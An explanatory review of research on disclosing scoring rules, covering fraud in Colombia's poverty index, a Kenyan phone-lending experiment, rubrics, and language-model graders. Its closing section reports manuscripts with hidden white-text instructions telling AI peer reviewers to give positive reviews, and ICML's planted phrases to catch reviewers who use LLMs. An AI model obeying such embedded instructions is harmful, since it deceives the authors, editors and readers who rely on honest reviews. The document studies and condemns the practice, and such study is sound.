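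*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026) proves that action recommendations can't lead people to harm themselves if they either follow the recommendation exactly or change nothing. People know what result they will get and what the change will cost them, so they change only if it is worth it. To be safe for people with every possible pattern of costs, an explanation that approximates the rule must never exaggerate what they would gain by moving to a better score.

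The paper tested this on 100 simulated people. LIME, a widely used tool that approximates a complicated model with a simple formula near one person's case, led 95% of them to make changes that left them worse off. Taylor expansions, which approximate the model with a curve, misled 49%. Action recommendations misled nobody, even when the program generated them at random.

This guarantee assumes that people follow the recommendation fully and that the rule stays the same while they act. Real people may follow it only partly, and an applicant who cut their debt to 57% would still fail. "Harm" here also means a loss to the person who makes the change, so a harmless recommendation can still encourage gaming. For example, a bank could safely advise an applicant to pay for a place on a stranger's credit card if the loan were worth more to them than the fee.

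The recommendation also doesn't have to be the best one for the applicant. If a loan is worth 10 to someone, they will follow a recommendation that costs them 9, even if an unmentioned change costing 1 would have been enough to get the loan. Vo and colleagues show that an evaluator can choose recommendations that make its predictions more accurate. That may be good for the bank, but applicants would need some other assurance that the advice also serves them.

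### Working out the rule from explanations

Each explanation reveals little, but people can combine their explanations to work out the rule, even if no two of their records differ in only one factor. If a score is a weighted sum of *d* features plus a constant, the rule has *d* + 1 unknown numbers. Anyone who collects *d* + 1 reports, each listing a person's features and score, can solve for these numbers, provided the reports are independent (none can be derived from the others).

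The loan rule has three features, so four reports are enough. These four applicants are all below the 60-month limits:

| Applicant | Months of on-time payments | Age of oldest account in months | Debt as % of income | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 20 | 70 |
| D | 30 | 50 | 10 | 100 |

Call the weights *p*, *a* and *b*, in the order of the columns. Subtracting A's report from each of the others removes the constant and leaves three equations:

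10*p* + 10*a* + 20*b* = 10

20*p* + 10*a* + 10*b* = 40

20*p* + 30*a* = 70

The only solution is *p* = 2, *a* = 1 and *b* = −1. Substituting these into A's report gives a constant of zero. The four applicants now know the rule for everyone below the limits, although the bank never published any weights.

Counterfactuals can reveal the rule even faster. If each one describes a record that would only just pass, it gives a point exactly on the boundary between approval and refusal. With three features, three independent points determine that boundary, which is all an applicant needs to know to pass.

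More complicated rules take longer to work out. A linear score with 300 features takes 301 reports to reconstruct, rounding makes those reports less precise, and a rule with many limits and exceptions has no single set of weights to find. But a lender that must give reasons to everyone it refuses can't safely assume that its rule will stay secret just because each refusal letter is vague. It could estimate how many letters someone would need to reconstruct the rule, and check whether credit-repair companies already have that many clients.

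### Unequal access to the rule

People who infer a rule from their acquaintances' records can learn only about features that differ among those records. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models groups whose members see each other's features and scores. If everyone in a group has the same amount of debt, they can't work out how much debt counts, however many scores they compare. In the model, people don't put effort into changes whose effect they can't infer, so two groups facing the same rule may work on improving different features.

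Some groups will probably also learn faster than others. The paper doesn't model this, but a network with 20 loan applicants a year could collect four reports in under three months, while a network with one would need four years.

An evaluator that wants people to improve may need to allow for these gaps. In one of the paper's examples, the first two features each contribute twice as much to true quality as the third. One group can learn the weights of the first and third features, and the other can learn the weights of the second and third. Weighting the features by their true importance produces a total improvement of about 1.11. Weighting all three equally raises the total to about 1.15, because both groups understand the third feature and work on it, but it also makes the score less accurate.

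Bechavod and colleagues find that a group's true quality can fall even when the evaluator chooses its rule to maximise total improvement. This happens only when the groups differ in which changes they find easy, so unequal information alone can't cause it. If one group finds every change harder by the same factor, neither group gets worse, though one may improve much more than the other. In simulations based on Taiwanese credit records, the gap in improvement between younger and older people was nearly seven times the gap between those with more and less education. Bechavod and colleagues chose these groups as plausible social networks and did not observe who actually shared information.

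Publishing the rule gives everyone the same information about it, but some people will still find it harder than others to adapt. In *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025) find that when everyone gets an equally noisy account of the rule, the gap between a group that can adapt easily and one that finds it harder is often smallest at an intermediate level of disclosure.

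Being somewhat vague about the rule can close the gap between groups by removing the gains of both, as a simplified example shows. Suppose each unit of some change raises a person's score by 1. Making *x* units of the change costs *x*²/2 in group A and *x*² in group B. If people know the rule, those in group A make one unit and gain 0.5 after costs, and those in group B make half a unit and gain 0.25. Now suppose the evaluator tells each person, at random, that a unit is worth either 0 or 2, and they believe it. Those who hear 0 do nothing. Those who hear 2 make twice as much change as they would if they knew the rule, and the cost cancels the benefit, so both groups gain nothing and the gap disappears.

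With still more noise, group A loses more than group B because its members find it easier to overspend on useless changes. People who know the account is unreliable will respond more cautiously and lose less. But Avasarala and colleagues acknowledge that each group does best when it knows the rule exactly, so an evaluator that narrows the gap by being vague harms the people it is trying to treat fairly.

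## What happened when scoring rules were revealed

How much harm disclosure does depends on how well real people understand a rule and how easily they can change what it measures, so mathematical models can't settle the question. Some of the best evidence of harm comes from Colombia, where the government gave a scoring formula to local officials, and from Kenya, where researchers showed one to the people they were scoring. Studies of students and freelance workers suggest that withholding the criteria has drawbacks too.

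### Colombia's poverty index

In the early 1990s Colombia began scoring families for poverty. Interviewers went door to door asking about housing, utilities, schooling, family members and income, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. An urban family that scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance, and later other benefits. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers.

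In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) analysed the records of about 18 million urban residents from 1994 to 2003. At first many people thought an interview was enough to qualify for benefits, and many municipalities conducted unusually many interviews around mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and this gap grew over the following years.

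The officials already had the program, so they might have found a passing set of answers by trial and error, but the pamphlet made this unnecessary.

To find invented interviews, Camacho and Conover searched for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical. They flagged about 415,000 people in the places and months where such matches were most common. Of those flagged, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half in a national survey from 1993. Interviewers recorded 91% of the flagged people after 1997. The 91% would mean little if most interviews took place after 1997 anyway, but the difference in scores doesn't depend on that figure.

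Records from one municipality list interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but they all scored 31 and had the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Neighbours copying each other's answers is very unlikely to explain this. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the recorded scores, so the cheats had usually changed the answers and let the program calculate the scores from them.

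Families cheated too, and there were stories of people hiding possessions and borrowing children. But Camacho and Conover focus on local politicians and the officials who handled the data, because politicians could use benefits to win votes. In the six months before a mayoral election, the gap at the cutoff was 0.18 standard deviations larger where the previous election had been one standard deviation closer. They found no such link in the preceding six months, or in the same months a year earlier.

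Outside scrutiny may have reduced the cheating, but the evidence for this is weak. A municipality with one standard deviation more community organisations or newspaper readers had a gap only 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations smaller. Camacho and Conover call this "suggestive", and such places may differ in other ways. The abstract of the journal version, Camacho and Conover (2011), keeps the result about elections but doesn't mention monitoring.

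Camacho and Conover also tested several innocent explanations:

- *The formula itself.* It might happen to produce more scores just below 47 than just above. But the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers give a smooth distribution.
- *The recession of 1999.* It might have made more families poor. But when they applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose respondents had no reason to lie, they found no gap at 47.
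- *Better targeting.* Officials might have learned to find poor families. But the number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly steady, and the municipalities doing the interviews didn't become poorer on average.

A recession or better targeting would also have lowered scores in general, without creating a sudden drop in numbers at exactly the cutoff.

The effect of the formula is harder to separate from the effect of the cutoff. During the same years, families were learning that they needed a low score, not just an interview, which gave politicians a new favour to offer. The study compares scores before and after the release, without a comparison group of municipalities that never received the formula. The cheating probably depended both on officials knowing the weights and on voters knowing that the cutoff of 47 mattered.

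Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of around 7% of the health and social security budget. Some of these people may have needed the help. In 1993, people at the cutoff lived on the equivalent of about $49 a month each, so many families just above it were also poor. But if politicians chose whom to help by loyalty, they spent money meant for the neediest on voters they favored.

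### What secrecy did for the later indexes

Colombia responded in 2003 by introducing a second version of the index with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. The government also restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. But Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that documents manipulation by individuals under the second index.

Even without knowing the weights, a family can guess that it should report fewer possessions. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites research from Indonesia in which people under-reported owning a flat-screen television by 16% in a follow-up survey after a census merely added a question about it.

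Colombia's third index still had outdated and manipulated records. For the fourth, the government replaced the numerical score with four lettered groups, according to a presentation by Pabon. It also began checking what people report against other records. Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital-rights organisation, objects that these checks stigmatise poor people as frauds. However, checking answers can catch lies that a secret formula doesn't prevent. Because the government changed several things at once, it's unclear from these later versions how much secrecy alone achieved.

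### The Kenyan experiment

In Colombia, people who handled the data received the formula. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested what happens when the people being scored see the formula. They imitated Kenya's popular phone-based lenders, which decide how much to lend partly from how applicants use their phones. These lenders hide their rules, but determined people can work them out. The paper cites a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to learn one lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

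Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people according to an algorithm's guess about them. They registered the design in advance with the AEA RCT Registry, expecting about 1,200 participants, and enrolled 1,557. Each participant installed an app that recorded calls, texts and other phone use.

In the first stage, the researchers recorded how people used their phones in weeks without incentives. In other weeks they paid people a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for each evening text, and measured how much their phone use changed.

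In the second stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it "guessed" that they had a certain characteristic, such as high income or intelligence. Some participants learned only what the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the formula in plain words, such as 5 shillings for every 10 calls, and could move sliders to see what they would earn. Once participants had seen the formula for a characteristic, they received no later challenge about that characteristic with the formula hidden.

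The researchers also compared two scoring rules. The standard rule used the behaviours that best predicted the characteristic when nobody had a reason to game them. The strategy-robust rule accounted for how people would change their behaviour once they knew the rule. Sending more texts doesn't make anyone richer or more intelligent, so any change people made in response to a rule was gaming. The experiment therefore measures the harm of disclosure where disclosure couldn't lead to improvement.

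### Why unequal ability to game does the harm

Suppose the app pays a fixed amount *α* plus *b* for each text. Someone who would naturally send *x* texts can send more, but each extra text is more of a nuisance than the last. If *k* extra texts cost them *ck*²/2 in effort, the next one costs about *ck*. They keep going until this equals *b*, the payment for it. They therefore send *b*/*c* extra texts:

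*x*\* = *x* + *b*/*c*

The same reasoning works for many behaviours at once. Now *x* is the list of a person's natural behaviours, *β* is the list of payments per unit, and *β*′*x* means multiplying each behaviour by its payment and adding up the results. The costs form a matrix *C*, which can also record that changing one behaviour makes another easier or harder to change. The person chooses *x*\* to maximise their payment minus their effort:

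*α* + *β*′*x*\* − ½(*x*\* − *x*)′*C*(*x*\* − *x*)

At the best choice, the gain from a little more of each behaviour equals its cost, so *β* = *C*(*x*\* − *x*), and therefore

*x*\* = *x* + *C*⁻¹*β*

Substituting this into the payment gives

*α* + *β*′*x* + *β*′*C*⁻¹*β*

The last term is the amount gaming adds to a payment. If gaming is equally hard for everyone, this amount is the same for every payment, and the evaluator can cancel it by lowering *α*, the intercept. Lowering *α* doesn't prompt more gaming, because *x*\* doesn't depend on *α*. The payments are then as accurate as if nobody had gamed, although people have wasted some effort. If gaming is harder for some people than for others, the amount varies, and no single change to *α* can cancel it for everyone.

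In an example with invented numbers, Ann would naturally send 50 texts and should receive 100 cents, while Ben would send 100 and should receive 200. The app pays 2 cents a text. If *c* is 0.1 for both, each sends 20 extra texts and earns 40 cents too much. The app can correct both payments by lowering *α* by 40 cents, but each person has still wasted 20 cents' worth of effort.

Now suppose Ann has a plan with free texts, so her *c* is only 0.02. At 2 cents a text, she sends 100 extra texts and Ben still sends 20. The table shows what happens at different payments per text if the app always sets *α* so that the average payment is right.

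| Payment per text | Texts Ann sends | Texts Ben sends | Ann receives | Ben receives | Error for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 150 | 120 | 180 cents | 120 cents | 80 cents |
| 1 cent | 100 | 110 | 145 cents | 155 cents | 45 cents |
| 0.5 cents | 75 | 105 | 142.5 cents | 157.5 cents | 42.5 cents |
| Nothing | 50 | 100 | 150 cents | 150 cents | 50 cents |

At 2 cents a text, the app pays the wrong person more and would do better to ignore texts. At half a cent, texts are slightly useful again. Halving the payment per text halves the information the app gets from people's natural behaviour, but cuts the amount gaming adds to a quarter.

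The strategy-robust method looks for the best compromise. If *y* is the payment a person ought to get, a standard method chooses *α* and *β* to minimise the average of

(*y* − *α* − *β*′*x*)²

The strategy-robust method minimises the average of

(*y* − *α* − *β*′(*x* + *C*<sub>*i*</sub>⁻¹*β*))²

where *C*<sub>*i*</sub> is person *i*'s costs. It judges each possible rule by the behaviour that the rule would cause. The evaluator doesn't know each person's costs when it applies the rule, so the method averages over the range of costs estimated in the first stage.

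Gaming can occasionally make payments more accurate, when the people who find it easiest are also the ones who deserve the highest payments. Björkegren and colleagues show this in a simulation, in which their method then puts more weight on the behaviours people game.

### What disclosure cost in Kenya

The first stage showed that some behaviours were much easier to change than others. According to the estimates, paying 1 cent per text would lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week, while paying 1 cent per call would lead to only about two more calls. The average length of people's calls was far harder to change. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

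The robust rule for income therefore put about three-quarters less weight on outgoing texts than the standard rule did, but only 13% less on outgoing calls.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared what the app paid people with what it should have paid them, given their actual characteristics. They squared the differences, averaged them and took the square root. Across all the characteristics, the errors were:

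| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Disclosing the robust rule increased its error by 11.3%, to a level 9.3% higher than the hidden standard rule's error (standard error 4.2 points). The 9.3% figure is the relevant one for an evaluator that now keeps a standard rule secret and is considering publishing a robust one.

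People who couldn't see the formula were poor at guessing it. Across all the challenges, only 38.5% of the average changes in behaviour were in the direction the app rewarded when the formula was hidden, compared with 75.4% when people could see it. Many of these changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Wrong guesses made the evaluator much less accurate in Ghalme and colleagues' simulations of hidden loan rules, where applicants could stop just short of a cutoff and be refused. The Kenyan app paid a little more or less for each action, so a wrong guess did less damage.

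The 23% estimate is uncertain because it depends on how the researchers analysed the experiment. The 2020 draft, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, put the two losses at 23% and about 8%, while a 2023 draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, put them at 17% and 6% from the same experiment.

Some participants had also practised, because the app had paid them in the first stage to change behaviours that later appeared in their formula. Without these people, the standard rule's error was $5.12 when hidden and $4.68 when shown, and the robust rule's was $4.41 when hidden and $4.11 when shown. Disclosure therefore didn't increase the error among the remaining participants. It probably didn't reduce it either, because the hidden figures are imprecise, with standard errors of 45 and 27 cents. Leaving out about 14% of the observations raised the standard rule's hidden error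 from $3.78 to $5.12, which suggests that the main comparison is fragile. The robust rule was more accurate than the standard one either way.

Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that they chose which characteristics to test partly by whether the standard and robust methods gave different rules, which favours rules that are easy to game. Disclosing a typical rule could therefore do less harm than disclosing the ones they tested.

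The app was also bad at predicting income. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so in the weeks without incentives, paying everyone the same amount would have increased the error by little more than 1%. A real lender with better predictors would have more accuracy to lose, but its predictors might also be harder to fake.

Few evaluators could run an experiment like this before publishing a rule. As a cheaper alternative, the researchers asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how much people would change each behaviour. The difficulty of changing each behaviour, as implied by these guesses, correlated at only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. The model still predicted that a robust rule based on the guesses would achieve about four-fifths of the possible gain for income, but none for intelligence.

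An evaluator could instead publish a standard rule and retrain it each time people adapt. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, this approach performed almost as well as the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse, because each new rule was fitted to how people had responded to the previous one.

### Giving students the marking criteria

Teachers often give students a rubric before they start an assignment. *Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and Self-Efficacy* (Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of studies comparing students who used rubrics with students who didn't. Across 21 studies, after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, rubrics raised performance by 0.45 standard deviations. That would move an average student to about the 67th percentile of a group without rubrics. The effects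 on students' confidence and on how well they managed their own learning were smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

This result fits the idea that people can't deliberately meet a standard they don't know. A student told that an essay must answer the strongest objection to its argument can't easily meet that criterion without doing so. A criterion such as "cites at least five sources" is easier to meet without learning anything, because the student can add sources they haven't read.

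The figure doesn't measure the effect of disclosure alone, though. Teachers may also use rubrics to explain the work or have students assess themselves and each other, and these activities could improve performance too. If a teacher marks with the same rubric that students have seen, some of the gain may come from students focusing on what earns marks and neglecting other qualities. To find out, researchers would need to test the students on a related task that the rubric doesn't cover.

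### A rating that freelancers couldn't understand

Hatim Rahman (2021) studied the opposite change in *The Invisible Cage*. An online freelancing platform introduced a rating algorithm with hidden criteria to distinguish better between freelancers. Over more than three years, Rahman interviewed people, collected documents and observed the platform as a registered user.

The freelancers knew that their scores affected their chances of getting work, but they couldn't tell what would raise or lower their scores. Some experimented with ways to improve them, while others cut back their activity on the platform. Their reactions depended on how successful they had been, how much they relied on the platform for income and whether their score had recently dropped. Rahman calls this an "invisible cage" because the platform controlled them through criteria they could neither identify nor predict.

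Secrecy made the score harder to game, but it also kept honest freelancers from learning how to improve. Rahman's study describes how people reacted but doesn't measure whether the new scores predicted good work more accurately, so the secrecy may still have benefited the platform.

### Comparing the cases

| | What people learned | Who learned it | How hard the proxies were to fake | What happened |
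|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | The exact formula | Municipal officials | Easy for officials, who handled the answers | Scores piled up just below the cutoff |
| Kenya | The exact formula | The people being scored | Easy for texts, harder for calls | The standard rule's error rose by 23% |
| Student rubrics | The criteria, usually with descriptions of good and bad work | The students | Often hard without doing better work | Performance rose by 0.45 standard deviations |
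| Freelance platform | Their scores, but not the criteria | The freelancers | Freelancers couldn't tell | Some experimented and others did less |

The results aren't on a common scale, because the Kenyan figure measures how well an algorithm guessed fixed characteristics, whereas the rubric figure measures how well students performed. A rubric could improve students' work and still make their marks a worse guide to who is most able. The cases also differ in several ways, so we can't tell whether rubrics work better because they are less exact than a formula, because a teacher reads the work, or because the criteria are harder to fake.

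We can learn little from the Kenyan experiment about how much secrecy harms the people being scored. Participants could ignore the challenge, and those who couldn't work out the formula lost at most a few dollars that week, whereas a freelancer who couldn't work out the rating might lose their main source of income.

The Colombian case shows that some people can fake a proxy more easily than others. A family that wanted to look poorer had to deceive an interviewer who could see its home, and had to prove who lived there with identity cards or birth certificates. An official only had to change the answers in a file. Disclosing a rule to officials is often safer than disclosing it to the public, but here the officials controlled the data and had votes to gain. Publishing the formula might have helped outsiders notice false scores, but it would also have taught more families what to hide.

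A strategy-robust formula would probably not have solved Colombia's problem, because officials lowered the scores of some families and not others. If every score had fallen by five points, the government could have lowered the cutoff from 47 to 42 and accepted the same families as before. But in the municipality where 45,000 people scored 31, a cutoff of 42 would have let all of them through while refusing honest families who scored between 43 and 47. To stop this kind of cheating, the government needed to check the answers, or stop letting people who could gain by changing them record them.

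## When the evaluator is a language model

The Kenyan app paid people by a formula, so the researchers could show them the whole decision rule. An employer that uses a language model to score application letters can't do this, because the model applies a rubric written in ordinary words, such as "shows initiative", through a process that nobody can write out in full. Publishing the rubric therefore reveals only part of what determines the score. The rest includes tendencies that nobody chose, such as giving higher marks to longer texts.

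Evaluators still have a strong reason to use these models. In an experiment in *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each to grade about 4,000 picture captions, at a total cost of $6,480. A language model graded the same captions for $11.67, plus a day of programming.

The people being judged can use language models too. An applicant can give the rubric to a model and ask for a letter that meets it. If the applicant knows which model the employer uses, they can also have that model mark their drafts.

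An evaluator can disclose that an AI is judging, the written rubric, or the model's actual tendencies, and each has different effects.

### Telling people that an AI will judge them

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. The researchers told half of them that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and the other half that a person would. On a seven-point scale, those who expected an AI described their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). Both differences are a little over 0.4 standard deviations.

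Another study compared these self-descriptions with what people say when nobody is assessing them. The average analytical score was 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI. The 1,138 participants answered again at least four days later, many with a different assessor. Goergen and colleagues calculate that if an employer accepted everyone who scored above 6, 27% of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them. Some of that 27% is probably due to chance, since people rarely give identical answers on two days.

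The effect was smaller when people had something to gain. To qualify for a research pool, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to between 10 (most analytical) and 26. The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to evaluate them and 18 for those who expected a person. In a pilot on the freelancing site Upwork, 278 applicants for an event-planning job showed a similar difference of 0.25 standard deviations, though the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment.

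People seem to do this because they believe an AI gives more weight to analytical ability than a human assessor does. When the researchers first asked participants to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, the participants ranked the attributes much as people facing a human assessor did. Participants who were told outright that it was a mistake to think algorithms can't handle emotion and intuition presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human did.

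These participants were guessing at a hidden rule, like the simulated borrowers in Ghalme and colleagues' study. The researchers had told them who would judge them but not the criteria, so they relied on a stereotype. In *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior* (2025), an article for managers, Goergen and colleagues recommend "radical transparency" about what the AI evaluates. That is a reasonable inference from the studies, but none of the studies tested it by giving people the real criteria.

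Keeping quiet about the AI may not help either. Goergen and colleagues also surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had taken a game-based test from a company that hadn't said who or what would assess them. On a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), their average guess was 4.69. Applicants who more strongly suspected an algorithm reported adjusting their behaviour more, though the correlation was weak (0.12). Adding a human to the assessment doesn't remove the effect. When people learned that an AI would handle the early stages and a human would make the final decision, their self-descriptions fell between those of the other two groups.

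Almog and colleagues found that people treat an AI judge differently from a human one even when they know the criteria. They asked 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures and told all of them that the captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate. A caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its picture. They told about half the workers that ChatGPT would judge them and told the rest that a graduate student would.

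| | Expecting ChatGPT | Expecting a human |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average mark from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Average mark from human graders (out of 9) | 5.07 | 4.97 |

Workers who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions got lower marks from ChatGPT than the other workers did. Human graders gave them slightly higher marks, apparently because they pasted more text and the human graders liked the pasted captions. Among captions of the same length, both ChatGPT and the human graders gave lower marks to those written for ChatGPT. This comparison is hard to interpret because the grader people expected also affected how much they wrote.

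An extra 100 characters raised the human graders' marks by about 1 point and ChatGPT's by about 0.5, so the workers were mistaken if they wrote more because they expected a machine to reward length more than a person would.

### Publishing the rubric

According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026), a language-model judge should be able to check each criterion in a rubric independently of the others. But the features that are easiest to check, such as length, are often the easiest to fake.

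In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) call a rubric "hackable" if a poor answer could easily get full marks. Typical signs are points for length, repeated keywords, or the number of sections or citations. In one of their examples, the task is to make a recommendation, and the rubric gives five points for at least ten advantages and five for at least ten disadvantages, without checking whether they are relevant or repeat each other.

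Suppose the task is to advise a bakery whether to lease or buy a van, using a two-page file of costs. The criterion could be rewritten like this:

| | Criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Lists at least ten advantages and ten disadvantages | 10 |
| Rewritten | Makes a recommendation that follows from the total cost over five years | 4 |
| | Gives up to three other considerations, each of which uses a different fact from the file and explains which option it favours | 2 each |

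A list of 20 generic points gets full marks under the original criterion but none under the rewritten one. The rewritten criterion still counts considerations, which Aich and colleagues accept if the rubric also makes padding useless.

Sensible criteria can still have the wrong weights. Another of their examples is a rubric for a decision memo that gives five points for the right filename, five for a particular figure, five for clear headings and one for the right recommendation. A memo that recommends the wrong thing can still get 15 points out of 16, or 94%. Anyone who saw this rubric would know to spend more time on the headings than on the recommendation. Aich and colleagues checked 48 rubrics written by experts and found that 10 tended to give more weight to less essential criteria. Five experts simulated by a language model judged which criteria were essential, so human experts might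 disagree.

An evaluator can look for these faults before publishing. When Aich and colleagues rewrote criteria to reward superficial features, the simulated panel became much less likely to rate them essential. Asking a language model to find the fault worked less well. It identified the right fault, or correctly found none, 57% of the time, and recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound.

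Publishing a vague criterion tells people little about how to meet it. Nobody can satisfy "the summary is clear" by counting anything, but the model has to judge clarity by some standard the rubric doesn't state. A more useful criterion specifies what a reader should be able to learn from the summary.

*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an experiment on hiding an AI grader's rubric. In the study, 48 university students used feedback from a language model to revise short essays that started at about 60 marks out of 100. One group saw only an overall mark and a general comment. A second group also saw the rubric and a mark for each criterion. A third could also click on the rubric to ask why they had received a mark and how to get a higher one. Each student also revised one essay without AI help beforehand and another afterwards.

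| | Marks gained with feedback | Increase in unaided gain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 16.2 | 4.2 |
| Rubric | 23.8 | 6.3 |
| Rubric with explanations | 30.8 | 9.7 |

The students who saw the rubric improved their essays more, and some of the benefit remained when they worked alone. This fits the gains from rubrics in ordinary classrooms. But each group had only 16 students, and those who saw the rubric also got more detailed marks, so the rubric alone may not explain the difference.

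The marks in the table also come from a language model, so students might have learned to please the grader instead of writing better. To check this, two writing tutors marked 96 of the essays without knowing which feedback the students had received. Their total marks agreed closely with the model's (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that the improvement was mostly real. Agreement was weaker on content (0.53) than on use of language (0.73), so the model might still have rewarded some padding. One student complained that the model's suggestions kept making the text longer without adding content.

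### What the model actually rewards

A language model may favour its own writing even if the rubric doesn't mention style. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models write their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, then asked each model to choose between versions. Most of the models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. On the paper's measure, this bias ranged from 67% to 82% across major models. Preferences between one model's writing and another's were less consistent.

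Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. If 20 in 100 human-written résumés made the shortlist, 25 to 32 in 100 model-written ones would. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so the bias may now be larger or smaller.

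If an employer told applicants about this bias, they could all easily have the model rewrite their résumés, and the bias would no longer favour some of them over others. That would be fairer than rewarding people who happened to choose the right tool. However, disclosure would penalise anyone who preferred to write their own résumé, and it would make the résumés more alike.

Keeping the bias secret protects nothing useful, because using the same model as the employer doesn't make someone better at the job. Applicants who know which model the employer uses can also discover the bias by testing the model themselves. The employer should therefore try to remove it. Xu and colleagues tried instructing the model to ignore a résumé's source, and combining its vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. These methods reduced the bias against human-written résumés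 by between 17% and 63%. An employer could measure the remaining bias by submitting the same 100 résumés in their original wording and in the model's, and then publish how often the verdict changed.

Researchers have also found that language-model judges favour longer answers and can be swayed by the order in which they see the answers, as Epstein notes in *Thumb on the scale* (2026). The same model can also give different verdicts on the same work. Epstein tested this with 378 moves in games where an AI referee decided how difficult each move was and a die roll decided whether it succeeded. Running the referee again with the same die rolls changed 14% to 16% of the outcomes when it set the difficulty freely, and 3% to 6% when it started from a number in a rulebook and could only adjust it.

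Epstein hasn't tested whether grading with a rubric behaves the same way. If it does, vague rubrics make the result more random, and even someone who knew the rubric and the model couldn't be sure of it. More specific criteria would then make verdicts easier to predict from a published rubric, though the model could still make the same mistake every time.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

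In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, using white text or tiny letters that a human reader wouldn't notice. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers on the preprint site arXiv. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two asked for both. The other three listed strengths for the review to praise and trivial faults for it to mention. The true number is probably higher, since authors could have removed the messages before posting their papers.

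Lin cites research in which inserted text raised AI reviewers' scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own tests, hidden messages had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments.

Some authors defended the messages as traps for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin replies that a genuine trap wouldn't benefit the author, and could, for example, tell the model to review a different paper. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also rejected the excuse in a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), calling hidden requests for a good review scientific misconduct even though it had banned reviewers from using language models. ICML compared these requests to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to accept one. Its *Peer-review Ethics* now forbids any attempt to manipulate language models through the text of a paper.

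For its 2026 meeting, the conference then used hidden messages to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use language models at all but did. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain that the organisers hid an instruction in every paper telling a model to include two phrases in its review. The organisers drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which gives over 14 billion possible pairs. They found 795 reviews that broke the agreement, about 1% of all reviews. They also rejected 497 papers because the person reviewing on behalf of the paper's authors had broken it.

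This worked even though the method was public for almost the whole review period. The organisers had followed Kerckhoffs's principle, keeping only the two phrases secret. Reviewers who knew the method could still have found and removed the instruction, so the check probably caught mainly careless reviewers.

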